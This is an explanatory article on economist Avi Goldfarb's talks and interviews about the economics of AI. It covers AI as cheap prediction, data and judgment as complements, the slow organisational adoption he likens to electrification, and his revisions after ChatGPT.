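# Avi Goldfarb's talks, podcasts and media interviews on the economics of AI

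## The first message, 2017 to 2019: AI makes prediction cheap

Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto who studies digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2017 he has explained the economics of AI to executives, civil servants, central bankers and podcast listeners. At first, his central claim was that recent AI is a cheap way to make predictions. From 2022 he added that firms see large gains only when they reorganise around the technology. After ChatGPT appeared late that year, he also had to work out how much of his account still applied to AI that writes text and code.

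Avi Goldfarb has a doctorate in economics from Northwestern University and joined Toronto's Rotman School of Management in 2002, according to his curriculum vitae (Goldfarb, 2022). He is a professor of marketing there and has held a chair in AI and healthcare since 2018. Since 2015 he has also been chief data scientist of the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme for science-based startups. The lab was founded by Ajay Agrawal (Technology Policy Institute, *The Economics of AI*, 2024), who wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022) with Goldfarb and a third Rotman economist, Joshua Gans. The lab prompted the first book. The economists told an audience at Google that they had watched a flood of AI companies arrive at the lab, according to notes by The Waiter's Pad (2018).

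Goldfarb gave much the same talk dozens of times in these years. He spoke at MIT in April 2017, at Google and Oxford in May 2018, and at the Festival of Economics in Trento, Italy, on 2 June 2018. He also gave the talk to committees of Canadian deputy ministers in 2017 and, by the end of 2019, to Netflix, Amazon, the Bank of Canada, the World Bank and the US Congressional Budget Office. The title of his episode of HBR IdeaCast, Harvard Business Review's podcast, summarizes his thesis: *How AI Is Making Prediction Cheaper* (2018). Talks at Google (2018) released the Google talk as a podcast in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, but Goldfarb and Agrawal were speaking in May 2018 and did not have such a system in mind.

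### From arithmetic to prediction

Goldfarb began his talk in Trento with the fictional machines people think of when they hear "AI", such as C-3PO, the obliging android of *Star Wars*, and Skynet, which turns on humanity in *The Terminator*. According to Festival dell'Economia's *Artificial intelligence*, a transcript of the talk, he said that the idea of truly intelligent machines was not crazy, but that it had nothing to do with why people were discussing AI in 2018. They were discussing it because of progress in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs find patterns in data, which Goldfarb called prediction technology.

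He then discussed the late 1990s, when the press said the internet had created a "new economy" with new rules. Economists disagreed. They said that searching, communicating and copying had become cheap, and that the old rules explained what happens when something becomes cheap. Cheap copying, for instance, was bound to make copyright and privacy major issues.

Goldfarb's clearest example was the computer. He told audiences that a computer does only arithmetic, and that its economic effect was to make arithmetic cheap. The first customers were people who already needed arithmetic done. Armies had employed teams of people, whose job title was "computer", to calculate where cannonballs would land. Accountants in the 1940s and 1950s spent their time adding up columns of figures. Machines took over both jobs. As arithmetic became cheaper still, engineers found that they could treat games, mail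 and music as arithmetic too, along with photography, which had until then relied on chemistry.

Goldfarb argues that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, as computers lowered the cost of arithmetic. He uses "prediction" in the statistician's sense of using the information one has to fill in information one lacks, whether or not it concerns the future. Banks predicted whether borrowers would repay, and insurers predicted claims, long before they had computers, so lending and insurance were the first places to use machine learning. The next uses required people to see other problems as prediction. Medical diagnosis is one, because a doctor uses symptoms to fill in their cause, and face recognition is another. Wladawsky-Berger (2017), writing after one of the early talks, gave the example of Google's translation service, whose quality rose about as much when Google rebuilt it around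 deep learning as it had in the whole decade before.

Driving was the example that needed the most explanation. Engineers had tried to write if-then rules for the car, but situations kept arising that no rule covered. The newer approach was to record human drivers over millions of miles and train the machine to predict what a good driver would do next. Klein (2017), in *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions*, reported the same example from the MIT seminar, where Goldfarb described linking a car's sensor data to its driver's steering, braking and accelerating.

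### What gains value when prediction is cheap

The argument also relies on the ideas of substitutes and complements. When coffee gets cheaper, people buy less tea, which is a substitute, and more cream and sugar, which are complements. Complements become more valuable when the thing they are used with gets cheaper. Human prediction is a substitute for machine prediction. To find the complements, Goldfarb broke a decision into steps. Somebody gathers data, makes a prediction from it, judges how much each possible result would be worth, and acts. A machine that improves the prediction makes the other steps more valuable.

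Data is one of them. "The more data you have, the better predictions you will be able to make," Goldfarb said in November 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Alston (2018) on the blog of the software company Appian. In Trento he had added the important qualification that predictions improve roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The tenth observation is therefore worth more than the hundredth, and halving the error takes about four times the data. So the amount of data alone does not explain why a few firms might dominate AI. Goldfarb said another mechanism is needed, such as a small lead in quality that attracts all the customers, who then supply more data.

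Judgment is the other complement, and Goldfarb narrowed his definition of it between 2017 and 2018. At MIT in 2017, he defined it as "anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data", which included ethics, emotional intelligence and defining tasks. A category this broad is hard to be wrong about, because it can include whatever machines fail to do. By 2018 he meant knowing what matters, that is, how good or bad each outcome of a decision would be.

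In Oxford, Goldfarb explained this with the example of an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain. According to Saïd Business School's *AI*, a write-up of the seminar, he then asked how carrying an umbrella through a dry day compares with getting wet without one. To illustrate, suppose getting wet causes a walker 10 units of annoyance, and carrying an umbrella, which keeps the walker dry, causes 2 whatever the weather. Without the umbrella, the average annoyance is 10 times the chance of rain, which equals 2 when that chance is 20%. The walker should therefore carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20% and leave it at home when it is below. A machine can predict the chance of rain, but the walker has to judge how annoying it is to get wet or to carry an umbrella.

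If the same walker is wearing a good suit to a job interview, getting wet costs 40. The threshold, which is the cost of carrying an umbrella divided by the cost of getting wet, then falls from 20% to 5%. The table shows the average cost of going without an umbrella, which can be compared with the cost of 2 for carrying one.

| Chance of rain | Getting wet costs 10 | Getting wet costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
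| 3% | 0.3: leave it | 1.2: leave it |
| 10% | 1.0: leave it | 4.0: carry it |
| 25% | 2.5: carry it | 10.0: carry it |

With the same forecast of a 10% chance of rain, the right decision is the opposite. *AI is not magic* (2018), an extract from *Prediction Machines* in the magazine of the accountancy body ICAEW, uses the same example with scores instead of costs: 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 8 for staying dry with one, and 0 for getting wet. If the chance of rain is 25%, taking the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it averages 7.5, so it is better to take it. Someone who hates umbrellas and scores carrying one at only 6 should leave it at home.

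According to the extract, cheap prediction will make judgment more valuable by turning habits into decisions all over the economy, so people will more often need to say what they want. Take the first walker in a town where it rains on a quarter of days. With no daily forecast, the best policy is to carry the umbrella always, at a cost of 2 a day. With a perfect forecast, the walker decides each day and carries it only when it will rain, which cuts the average cost to 0.5. More decisions don't necessarily mean that each one needs more judgment, though. With a perfect forecast, the walker need only know that getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella, not whether it is five times worse or twenty.

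Goldfarb used a scene from the film *I, Robot* to illustrate a decision with higher stakes. A man and a girl are trapped in a sinking car, and a robot can save only one of them. The robot estimates the man's chance of survival at 45% and the girl's at 11%, so it saves the man, who later insists that 11% was enough and that a human would have known it. The robot's choice is right if the two lives count equally. Saving the girl would be right only if her life counted for more than about four times the man's. Goldfarb said in Trento that people seldom state such a ratio because they predict and judge at the same time. Working with a prediction machine requires them to state it, and he thought this would be a key skill, perhaps the most important one.

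The publicity for the Google talk placed judgment "firmly in the realm of humans". But when asked in Trento a few weeks later whether machines could learn it, Goldfarb said yes, given the right data. Amazon's recommendations already predict how much customers value things. He saw two limits. Machines do badly with rare events, such as earthquakes, because there are few past cases to learn from. They also fail at cause and effect unless someone can run experiments or simulations, because nobody has data on what would have happened otherwise. His own driving example shows how much judgment machines can learn within those limits, since a car that imitates good drivers learns how they weigh speed against safety as well as how they steer. In FBK Magazine's *When the cost of artificial intelligence goes down, extraordinary things will happen* (2018), an interview from the same festival, Goldfarb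 fell back on a higher-level role for people, saying a human would still decide whether to let the machine supply the judgment. He had to reconsider which skills this leaves safe after ChatGPT.

### Step 132

When audiences asked about their jobs, Goldfarb replied that AI companies mostly sell tools for single tasks. Goldman Sachs had counted 146 steps in taking a company public. Goldfarb imagined that step 132 was a prediction problem and the bank gave it to a machine. The bank would no longer need a person for that step, but it would do the middle of the process so much better that it might want more people for steps 131 and 133. This is the cream-and-sugar argument applied within one firm, since improving step 132 raises the value of the work on either side of it.

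Goldfarb's example sounded optimistic in Oxford. In Trento he was more careful and called the net effect on employment "ambiguous", which is all that the reasoning supports. Step 132 is a hypothetical case. His historical evidence was accountants, who no longer had to add up figures but kept their profession because the people who had done the sums turned out to know best how to use them.

*Prediction Machines* also describes workers who lost business, London's black-cab drivers. They spend an average of three years memorising the city's streets for an examination called the Knowledge. Then navigation apps gave everybody the fastest route for free. As the extract puts it, no cabbie got worse at the job, but millions of other drivers got better, and the number of black-cab rides fell. Driving skill was the complement here and did gain in value, but many other people had it too. Accountants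 kept their place because few outsiders could do the rest of their work. So the step 132 argument is good news for workers whose remaining skills are scarce, but it may not be for others.

In Trento, Goldfarb described three kinds of work he expected people to do. Some would build the machines and understand when they fail. Others would decide which values the machines should follow, which he hoped might create jobs for humanities graduates in the long run. A third group would do work that audiences want humans to do, such as professional sport, since few people would pay to watch robots race.

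### Forecasts and advice

The best-known forecast concerned Amazon. By Goldfarb's reckoning, he bought about one in twenty of the items it recommended to him. That is impressive with millions of products to choose from, but customers still shopped first and Amazon shipped afterwards, as with a mail-order catalogue. He asked audiences to imagine turning up the accuracy of the recommendations like a dial. At some point Amazon would do better to send the goods first, let customers keep what they liked and collect the rest. Finding that point is another version of the umbrella problem. If each item kept earns Amazon an extra 6 and each return costs it 4 (again, illustrative figures), shipping unasked is profitable when the chance that the customer keeps the item exceeds 40%, far above Goldfarb's one in twenty, or 5%. Goldfarb mentioned that Amazon held a patent on "anticipatory shipping", but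 said he had no idea whether it would happen.

Goldfarb also applied the argument to hiring. Algorithms were already sifting CVs, and he told FBK Magazine that people read a few CVs well but cope badly with 300. He said in Oxford that, with good enough predictions, an employer could identify the person it wanted, be fairly sure they would accept, and make an offer without an application. This looks harder than the Amazon case because firms lack data on what would have happened otherwise, a problem Goldfarb raised in Trento. A firm learns how its own recruits turned out but hears little about the people it rejected. He also expected airport lounges to lose their purpose, since travellers sit in them only because they cannot predict how long the journey to the gate will take.

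He called these ideas thought experiments and put no dates on them, which makes them hard to refute. He also admitted in Trento to being "a little underwhelmed" by what AI could do at the time, and said that closing the gap between that and the forecasts depended on how fast prediction improved. He was more definite when he spoke to Alston in November 2018, predicting that more companies in insurance, finance, healthcare and retail would adopt AI over the next couple of years, and that in 10 to 20 years the most successful companies would all be using it in some form. He later conceded that the transformation was taking longer than he had expected.

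In Oxford he advised managers to look for the prediction problems in their own organisations and ask which task a tool could help with. They should also ask what compromises they were making because they predicted badly, and how fast prediction was improving in their industry. In Trento he talked about when to put a machine into real use, where it learns fastest but its mistakes also do the most harm. A fast-food restaurant puts a new cashier on the till after a day or so, but an airline trains its pilots for much longer. Google could release suggested email replies when very few of them were right, because a bad suggestion does the user no harm, whereas a self-driving car with that record would be a disaster. He also said that a company that declares itself "AI first", as Google had, must decide what comes second. At Google, the AI team moved to desks next to the boss, displacing other people.

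This advice does not fully match the forecasts. Goldfarb told Alston that the most exciting opportunities lay in new business models, not in cutting costs, yet searching for prediction problems task by task mostly turns up places to cut costs. Goldman Sachs could automate step 132 and leave the other 145 steps alone, but Amazon could not ship goods before customers ordered them without building a system to collect the ones they did not want.

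## Why industries change slowly: the message from 2022 on

In their second book, *Power and Prediction*, Goldfarb, Agrawal and Gans tried to explain why most companies had used AI only to improve single steps. Goldfarb described the argument on 31 October 2022, two weeks before the book's release and a month before ChatGPT's. According to the transcript of the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, the three had expected a revolution in 2018 because machines could suddenly translate languages and label pictures. When it hadn't come after a couple of years, they supposed that too little of the economy was digital. Then the pandemic moved work online and they expected the revolution again, but months later AI had still transformed very few industries.

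In *Power and prediction*, a University of Toronto interview from around the time of the book's release, Goldfarb dated the disappointment to 2021. Google, Amazon and a handful of others had changed, but most businesses the economists dealt with had found only small improvements. He saw two possible explanations. AI might matter less than they had thought, or it might matter as much as steam and electricity, which also took decades to change much. The book argues for the second, but weak results in 2021 fit both equally well, so its argument depends on the history and on examples.

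In May 2026, in the Justified Posteriors podcast episode *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping*, Goldfarb described an earlier prompt for the three economists' work on how whole systems change. In a 2019 paper, they had treated a job as a list of tasks and asked which ones a machine would take over. That summer Timothy Bresnahan, one of the economists who introduced the idea of general purpose technologies, took Goldfarb aside at a conference and told him he hated the paper. Bresnahan objected that large technological change does not happen task by task, a point that applies equally to step 132 at Goldman Sachs. Goldfarb said the objection led to all their later work on systems.

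Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb turned the objection into a formal model in *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change* (2024). The tasks in an organisation depend on each other, and relying on predictions makes decisions vary more, which makes them harder to coordinate. Goldfarb's example in the Toronto interview was an emergency department that uses AI to decide how urgent each case is. Suppose staff used to send about 20 patients a day for a scan, and with better predictions they send 5 one day and 35 the next. The average is still 20, but a scanner with room for 25 is mostly idle on the first day and leaves 10 people waiting on the second. To benefit fully, the hospital also has to change its staffing. If it can predict heart attacks well enough, it can skip the test and send patients straight to treatment.

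### Electricity, 1880s to 1920s

Goldfarb took his main precedent from economic historians, among them Paul David and Warren Devine. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. Power dissipated with distance, so owners packed the machines around the engine, and materials travelled back and forth between machines. By the 1880s it was clear that electricity would be important. The first factories to adopt it replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved a little on power.

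Over the next 40 years, owners realised that they could put a machine anywhere. They spread the machines out in the order of the work, so that materials came in at one end and finished goods left at the other. Productivity rose sharply only after that. The median American factory and household did not have electricity until the 1920s. Goldfarb said in a June 2025 talk, recorded in Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Avi Goldfarb* (2025), that electricity mattered because it was distributed power, not because it was cheap.

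Goldfarb calls the swapped motor a point solution, because it replaces one part of a process and leaves the rest as it was. The new layout is a system solution, a redesign around what the technology makes possible. He uses "Between Times" for the years when people can see the technology's potential but have not yet worked out the redesign. In October 2022 he thought AI was at the equivalent of the 1880s.

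Electricity was slow to raise productivity, on this account, because it is a general purpose technology. Such technologies spread across the economy and raise productivity through further inventions in the industries that use them. Some other technologies raise productivity once and then level off, but inventions by the users of a general purpose technology encourage its makers to improve it, and the improvements encourage more inventions. Goldfarb estimates that computers took 40 years to show up in productivity statistics and the internet took about 25.

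In a 2023 conversation that UX Magazine released in February 2026, Goldfarb added that every system solution has a point solution at its centre, only in a different system. The electric motor was the same in both kinds of factory. Point and system solutions therefore differ in how much the owner changed around the motor. Sorting them by how much the owner gained would make it true by definition that large gains need system solutions.

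### Taxi drivers and underwriters

On the October 2022 podcast, Goldfarb discussed a point solution from a study released that morning: software that suggests routes where taxi drivers are likely to find customers. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that the software cut the time drivers spent cruising for passengers. Only the less skilled drivers gained, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and the best drivers by 14%. Uber also used predictions about routes and where people would want rides, but it combined them with digital dispatch and its own pricing to create a new kind of transport business.

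The comparison explains the two terms well, but it does not measure how much more a system solution is worth, because the 14% describes a gap between drivers and Goldfarb gave no figure for Uber. Many of the less skilled drivers did not use even the simple tool, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap*.

Goldfarb sees a bias at the Creative Destruction Lab towards point solutions, in which a machine does one step of existing work. Investors and mentors push startups to find a customer who can see a clear, measurable saving, and point solutions make that saving easiest to show. Yet he said the lab's biggest successes were companies that offered customers something new. In San Francisco in 2025 he named two industries that prediction had already transformed, taxis and advertising. Between 1998 and 2005, algorithms took over much of the work of selling adverts from people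 who had relied on charm. Both changes were under way before *Prediction Machines* came out in 2018, and he still had no newer example to give.

Goldfarb's fullest account of why firms resist change is about home insurance. Insurers make money by pricing risk, and the underwriters who do the pricing are usually the most powerful people in the company. With sensors and satellite images, an insurer can now predict each hazard in a house separately. It could install a device that detects a leaking pipe, shuts off the water and calls a plumber.

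Suppose a burst pipe costs $10,000 and happens in 2% of homes each year, for an expected loss of $200 per home. A sensor that costs $50 a year and prevents three-quarters of the bursts cuts the expected loss to $50, so the insurer and the customer have $100 a year to share. But underwriters then have only $50 of risk to price, and the company's success depends on persuading people to install sensors, which is a job for marketing, a department that has seldom had much power in insurance firms. Goldfarb expected underwriters to resist for this reason, even if everybody in the company could see the opportunity.

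An insurance startup has no underwriting department to placate, though it has to win customers' trust and satisfy regulators whom established insurers lobby. Goldfarb thought one such startup, Lemonade, was promising but would not predict which company would succeed. He also doubted the usual advice that big firms should disrupt themselves. A firm might spend 10% of its revenue preparing for a change that is 20 to 50 years away. Even with the right timing, it can make only one or two bets, while outsiders make many. He thought it might be rational for a big firm to take the profits while they last and try to buy a successful newcomer later.

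### Flint's lead pipes

Goldfarb uses Flint, Michigan, as an example of people overruling a prediction that worked. In 2014 the city changed its water source without treating the water properly, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. The city's records of which homes had lead pipes were incomplete and unreliable, so university researchers built a model to predict which homes had them. In Goldfarb's account of October 2022, the model was about 80% accurate. Residents complained that crews were digging up other people's pipes but not theirs, politicians ordered the crews to go street by street, and the success rate fell to about 20%. People sued, a judge ordered the city to follow the model, and the rate went back up to 70%.

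The pattern is right, but his figures are hit rates (the share of digs that found a dangerous pipe), not the model's accuracy. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) reported that the model was 91.6% accurate on homes held back for testing. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, gave an early hit rate of 80 to 82% in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019). The yearly figures in the table come from *MLive* (2019), in which BlueConduit, the researchers' own company, summarizes local reporting.

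The costs follow from a formula in *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020). Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found a safe one. If the hit rate is r, finding one dangerous pipe takes 1/r digs, so each replacement costs 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1) dollars.

| Digs | Hit rate | Cost of 100 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, city using the model | 70% | $630,000 |
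| 2018, model dropped | 15% | $2.2 million |
| 2019, homes on the model's list | 64% | $670,000 |
| 2019, other homes | 3% | $10.2 million |

The 2017 results were not all due to the model. Abernethy and colleagues wrote that it had less influence on which homes got new pipes than on which ones crews inspected, because replacement was politically harder. In autumn 2016, officials picked homes for other reasons, such as high lead readings or young children, and 165 of the first 171 digs found lead. The comparison within 2019 and the map of 2018 are better evidence for the model. In 2018, crews made 417 digs in a precinct that the model ranked among the least likely to have lead, and found practically none.

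Goldfarb also simplified the politics. The model fell out of use when the city brought in the engineering firm AECOM, which chose homes by criteria such as active water accounts and old records, according to Water Online (2019). The mayor then told the firm to check every house on selected blocks. WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* does confirm that residents thought the model unfair. To settle the court case, the city agreed to go back to the model, and both sides asked the court to approve the settlement, according to *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, a statement by NRDC, one of the plaintiffs.

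By the time the work ended in June 2025, the city had checked 28,000 pipes and replaced nearly 11,000, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. Crews therefore dug at most homes regardless of what the model predicted, and its main benefit was to get lead out of the ground sooner. This supports Goldfarb's view that dropping the model was a mistake. Going first to the homes most likely to have lead pipes made other residents wait, but going street by street left families drinking from lead pipes for longer.

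Goldfarb drew a hopeful lesson from Flint. When a machine makes the prediction separately from the decision, everybody can see when a decision is bad, which makes it hard to defend. He expected the same to happen with discrimination in lending and hiring. His host, Scott Wallsten, objected that many decisions have no outcome as clear as Flint's. In hiring, for example, firms learn little about the people they reject. Even in Flint, it took a lawsuit to bring the model back.

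### Radiologists and rapid tests

Many people had expected AI to replace radiologists, whose job of reading medical scans looks like a pure prediction task. In October 2022 Goldfarb gave three reasons why it had not: no AI could yet make all the predictions that radiologists make from images, regulators take five to ten years to approve medical technology, and people tend not to fire themselves.

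He supported the last reason with the example of hospital typists. Radiologists dictate their findings, and hospitals used to employ people, later often in India, to type them up. Software now does this in most hospitals. Unlike the radiologists, the typists had no say in how the department worked. Goldfarb called the evidence suggestive. When Wallsten asked whether the typists had found similar work as medical scribes, Goldfarb said he had not looked up the numbers.

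Only two of these reasons support his theory of slow change. If no machine can do a radiologist's whole job, the technology is inadequate, and reorganising the hospital would not fix that. Goldfarb expected some change in radiology within about five years, or by 2027. In June 2025 he told the San Francisco Fed that there were still plenty of radiologists.

Goldfarb encountered the problem of rules himself during the pandemic. In the summer of 2020, about one American in a thousand had COVID. Gans had argued in a book that spring that for everyone else the pandemic was an information problem, since people could work safely if they knew who was infectious. The three economists, working with a political scientist, an epidemiologist and an engineer, looked for a tool to provide that information. None of the AI tools they tried worked. By September they had settled on the rapid test, but it was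 illegal to use in Canada. When it became legal, a health professional had to administer it with a swab deep in the nose, and no workplace could arrange that twice a week. Workers without sick pay also had reason to avoid testing. Clearing these obstacles took about a year.

Goldfarb concluded that the prediction is sometimes the easy part. It was the easy part in this case only because a chemical test did what AI could not. He acknowledged that health officials were learning how well rapid tests worked, so some of the delay was useful. He still expected such barriers to come down eventually, partly because human decisions are often so poor and partly because governments do not want to fall behind countries that use AI.

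### Wide use, little transformation

By June 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using AI tools. When Goldfarb was asked in San Francisco whether this was having a meaningful impact on business, he said "probably not" so far. He expected the largest gains in health care and education, where productivity has grown very slowly for decades. But productivity there has grown slowly because change is difficult, sometimes for good reasons such as patient safety and sometimes because of vested interests and weak competition. He was confident that AI would transform many parts of the economy within 30 years, but he expected it to transform only a few within two years, and probably not the ones with the most to gain.

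One of his examples was software that listens to a doctor and a patient and fills in the medical record. It saves time and lets the doctor look at the patient instead of a screen. But it may also record every word, which raises questions about privacy and about liability if one word is wrong. Financial advisers have a similar problem, because the rules for their notes are designed for summaries. The software works in both fields, but the rules are designed for notes taken by a person.

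Around the same time, on the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's podcast *Canada's Economy, Explained*, Goldfarb discussed why Canada had led in AI research but lagged in using it. He and Agrawal had spent years urging Canadian companies to invest. The companies believed them about the technology but did not know what to do with it, so they planned to let someone else work it out and then copy them quickly. Goldfarb warned that because software spreads so easily, the foreign firm that works it out may take the Canadian customers too. He also worried that new rules would make AI too much trouble to use in health care, education and finance.

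This is in tension with his 2023 comment that waiting could be rational for an established company, but both can be true. A company that waits may lose little if it can later buy what it needs to catch up, but if all of a country's companies wait, the country may end up importing the new industry's products. Slow reorganisation alone cannot explain why Canada is behind, though, because he said that few organisations anywhere had reorganised.

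A year later, the American figures were still much as he had described. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper largely completed in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Its effect on national productivity appeared small, and the recent pickup in productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI spread. They also judged that AI has the marks of a general purpose technology, because it is spreading widely and prompting related inventions, and the core technology keeps improving. They thought large and lasting productivity gains likely.

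All this is what one would expect at this stage, both in the Between Times and from a technology whose gains will stay modest. A sharper test would be whether firms that reorganised around AI gained much more than firms that only added tools. Some businesses are already betting that reorganising will bring larger gains. Rivaton (2026), in *Who Will Solve the AI Productivity Puzzle?*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting up consulting businesses to work their models into the processes of mid-sized companies, while firms had yet to turn hours saved on tasks into measurable output.

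### Can 40 years be a forecast?

Goldfarb said in October 2022 that, if everybody simply waited, AI might take another 25 to 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. He drew that range from three successful technologies, but he did not measure them all in the same way. For electricity he counted the years until the median factory had it, and for computers the years until economists could see the effect on productivity. These examples give us reason to expect a long wait, but we cannot use them to predict how long it will be.

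AI has spread faster than electricity did, since a factory needed wiring and an office worker needs only a web browser. But factories that got electricity early still had to wait for the large gains because they had kept their old layout, so fast adoption does not necessarily shorten that wait. A better reason to expect a shorter wait is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help companies reorganise, although it cannot make underwriters give up their power. It can write the software that a reorganised company would need, and Carollo and colleagues noted that it already appears to be speeding up research and development.

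Goldfarb has changed his view on this question slightly. He told the Canadian podcast that he had underestimated how fast the technology would improve, and now compared the present to the 1890s. He remained sceptical that organisations would change as quickly, but said there was no proof that adoption is always slow. In May 2026 he still expected rapid technical progress to meet "meaningful barriers to widespread diffusion".

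Goldfarb has hoped that knowing this history would shorten the wait to five or ten years, or a little longer. Five years from October 2022 is October 2027, which looks too early for the economy as a whole, given the Federal Reserve evidence from mid-2026. Knowing the history also helps with only part of the problem. A factory owner who knew in 1885 that electricity required a new layout would still have had to invent one, and Goldfarb admitted in 2025 that it was hard to tell any particular organisation what to do. People who expect to lose from the change would also still oppose it, even if they knew the history.

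Goldfarb can offer a way to look for the redesign. In the Toronto interview he suggested starting from an organisation's mission and asking where bad predictions force it to compromise. In 2023 he added that patient leaders can reach the redesign in steps, by choosing tools that fit both the old system and the new one. A leak sensor might be such a tool for a home insurer, since it would help the underwriters price the risk now and let the company shut off the water later.

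## After ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026: what Goldfarb kept and what was revised

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after Goldfarb compared AI to electricity in the 1880s, and interviewers soon asked whether he had changed his mind. It was the first question on the *Invest Like the Best* podcast episode released on 21 March 2023. Josh Tyson and Robb Wilson also asked it first when they interviewed him that year, apparently in spring, though UX Magazine did not release the conversation until 2026. Goldfarb told them that the changes had come faster than he expected but had not really altered his view of the opportunity or the difficulties. Writing had turned out to be a prediction problem, as diagnosis and translation had before it. ChatGPT still makes predictions, because it fills in missing information, in this case text.

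Tyson asked whether generative AI (models that produce text, code or images on request) was disrupting economics. Goldfarb said no, for the reason he had given in Trento about the internet. He had seen one effect of easier writing in his classroom. When a student asked whether the class could use ChatGPT for assignments, he said of course they could, but nobody now had an excuse for bad grammar. He had always been lenient about grammar with the students, about half the class, who had grown up speaking another language.

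Wilson described software that a machine writes for a single use and then throws away. Goldfarb saw this as a kind of personalisation. A firm that can predict what each case needs does not have to follow the procedure that works best on average, just as someone with a good forecast does not have to carry an umbrella every day.

### Who profits when predictions are cheap

Wilson also raised a threat to OpenAI from a language model that reportedly rivalled GPT-3.5, which Stanford researchers had built for $600, using GPT-3.5 in the process. Goldfarb doubted that the Stanford model was as robust but accepted the claim for the sake of argument. He reasoned that if anyone can copy a model for almost nothing, nobody can earn much by selling its predictions. Much the same happens if half a dozen companies each spend billions on similar models and compete on price.

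Goldfarb expected companies to keep building AI models even if the models became a commodity, because the profit would move to whatever people need alongside the predictions. Every answer takes computing power, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell. Owners of unique data could also do well if the data goes out of date quickly, because customers would have to keep buying it. And a company that sells a treatment gains when more people get a diagnosis. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease, doctors recognise 4,000 of them, and the drug's maker earns $1,000 a year on each patient. A free AI tool that finds another 4,000 is worth $4 million a year to the company, so it has a reason to fund the tool.

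So far, investors have not treated the model makers as sellers of a commodity. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO", though a successful share sale shows only that investors expect profits. The case for unique data has also weakened. When Goldfarb appeared on Justified Posteriors in May 2026, co-host Andrey Fradkin said that training a weaker model on a firm's own data had mostly been a worse choice than using the best general model. Goldfarb agreed that for the first stage of training, data is "essentially interchangeable" and builders just need more of it. He thought unique data still mattered at later stages, and to firms that want to adapt a model themselves.

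### Writing and coding

When young people at the San Francisco Fed wanted to know in June 2025 which skills to learn, Goldfarb was wary of answering because he had got the same question wrong before. In *The Disruptive Economics of AI*, Goldfarb (2025) recalled telling audiences in 2017 and 2018 that self-driving cars were close and radiology seemed to be in trouble, but that writing and coding seemed "inherently human". AI then became good at writing and coding, while the cars were late and the radiologists kept their jobs. In 2025 he advised learning how to learn, because he felt sure only that the skills needed in 10 or 15 years would be different.

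His own theory should have made him more careful, because he was telling the same audiences that nobody had thought of music or photography as arithmetic until arithmetic became cheap. *Prediction Machines* even discussed machine translation, which produces sentences. His mistake about driving was smaller and concerned timing. In May 2026 he called self-driving vehicles "now imminent", when some were already on Californian highways.

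In an interview released on 4 May 2026, Fradkin and his co-host, Seth Benzell, began by asking Goldfarb what the first book had got wrong. Goldfarb said he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He said the book had three ideas: AI makes prediction cheaper, people find unexpected uses for anything that becomes cheap, and data and judgment become more valuable as a result. For three or four years, he and his co-authors had concentrated on cheaper prediction and its complements. He said the unexpected uses "kind of got lost", and he now thought they were perhaps the most important part.

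He also said that people no longer think about using AI in terms of identifying prediction problems, which he used to advise managers to do. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter does not first work out what information is missing. This makes the theory less useful as a guide, because managers could act on the old advice but cannot list uses that nobody has thought of. Goldfarb still thinks the word "prediction" is useful. In 2025 he said it helps users see what the machine needs from people and remember that its answers are uncertain.

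A few weeks later, Kevin Bryan, a colleague of Goldfarb's at Rotman, described a different error to Benzell and Fradkin on *Justified Posteriors*. Bryan had reviewed the main books on the economics of AI and thought that the ones written before language models had held up well. But he said Goldfarb and his co-authors would now admit that the main obstacle to getting value from AI is fitting it into organisations. They had already made that correction in their second book, *Power and Prediction*, before ChatGPT. In May, Goldfarb had admitted an error that remained in that book, which was that they had misjudged how many kinds of work would turn out to be prediction.

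### Delegated judgment

In Goldfarb's early talks, the machine supplied a forecast and a person decided what to do with it. ChatGPT supplies finished text, so OpenAI has already decided much of what counts as a good answer. In response, Goldfarb asked whose judgment a user is relying on.

In June 2025 he explained this by returning to the sinking-car scene from *I, Robot*, in which saving the girl is right only if her life counts for more than about 4.1 times the man's. The robot's makers had set that ratio at 1, so that "a life is a life", long before the accident, and the people in the water had no say in it. With a ratio of 2, the robot would have saved a girl with more than a 22.5% chance of survival over a man with a 45% chance. Goldfarb said that anyone choosing between Grok, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere is likewise choosing the values that those companies' leaders have put into their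 models.

A language model is harder to inspect than the robot in the film because it has no single number to look up. A customer has to find out what its answers favour by trying it on many cases.

On Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb turned this into advice for buyers. An organisation should decide what results it wants before it talks to vendors, because otherwise they will persuade it to want the results they sell. It must then choose a vendor and decide how firmly, and by what means, to control what the model produces. He described a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organisation. Five years earlier the man's job was to build tools, but now 20 or more people offer him one every week, and he picks one or two.

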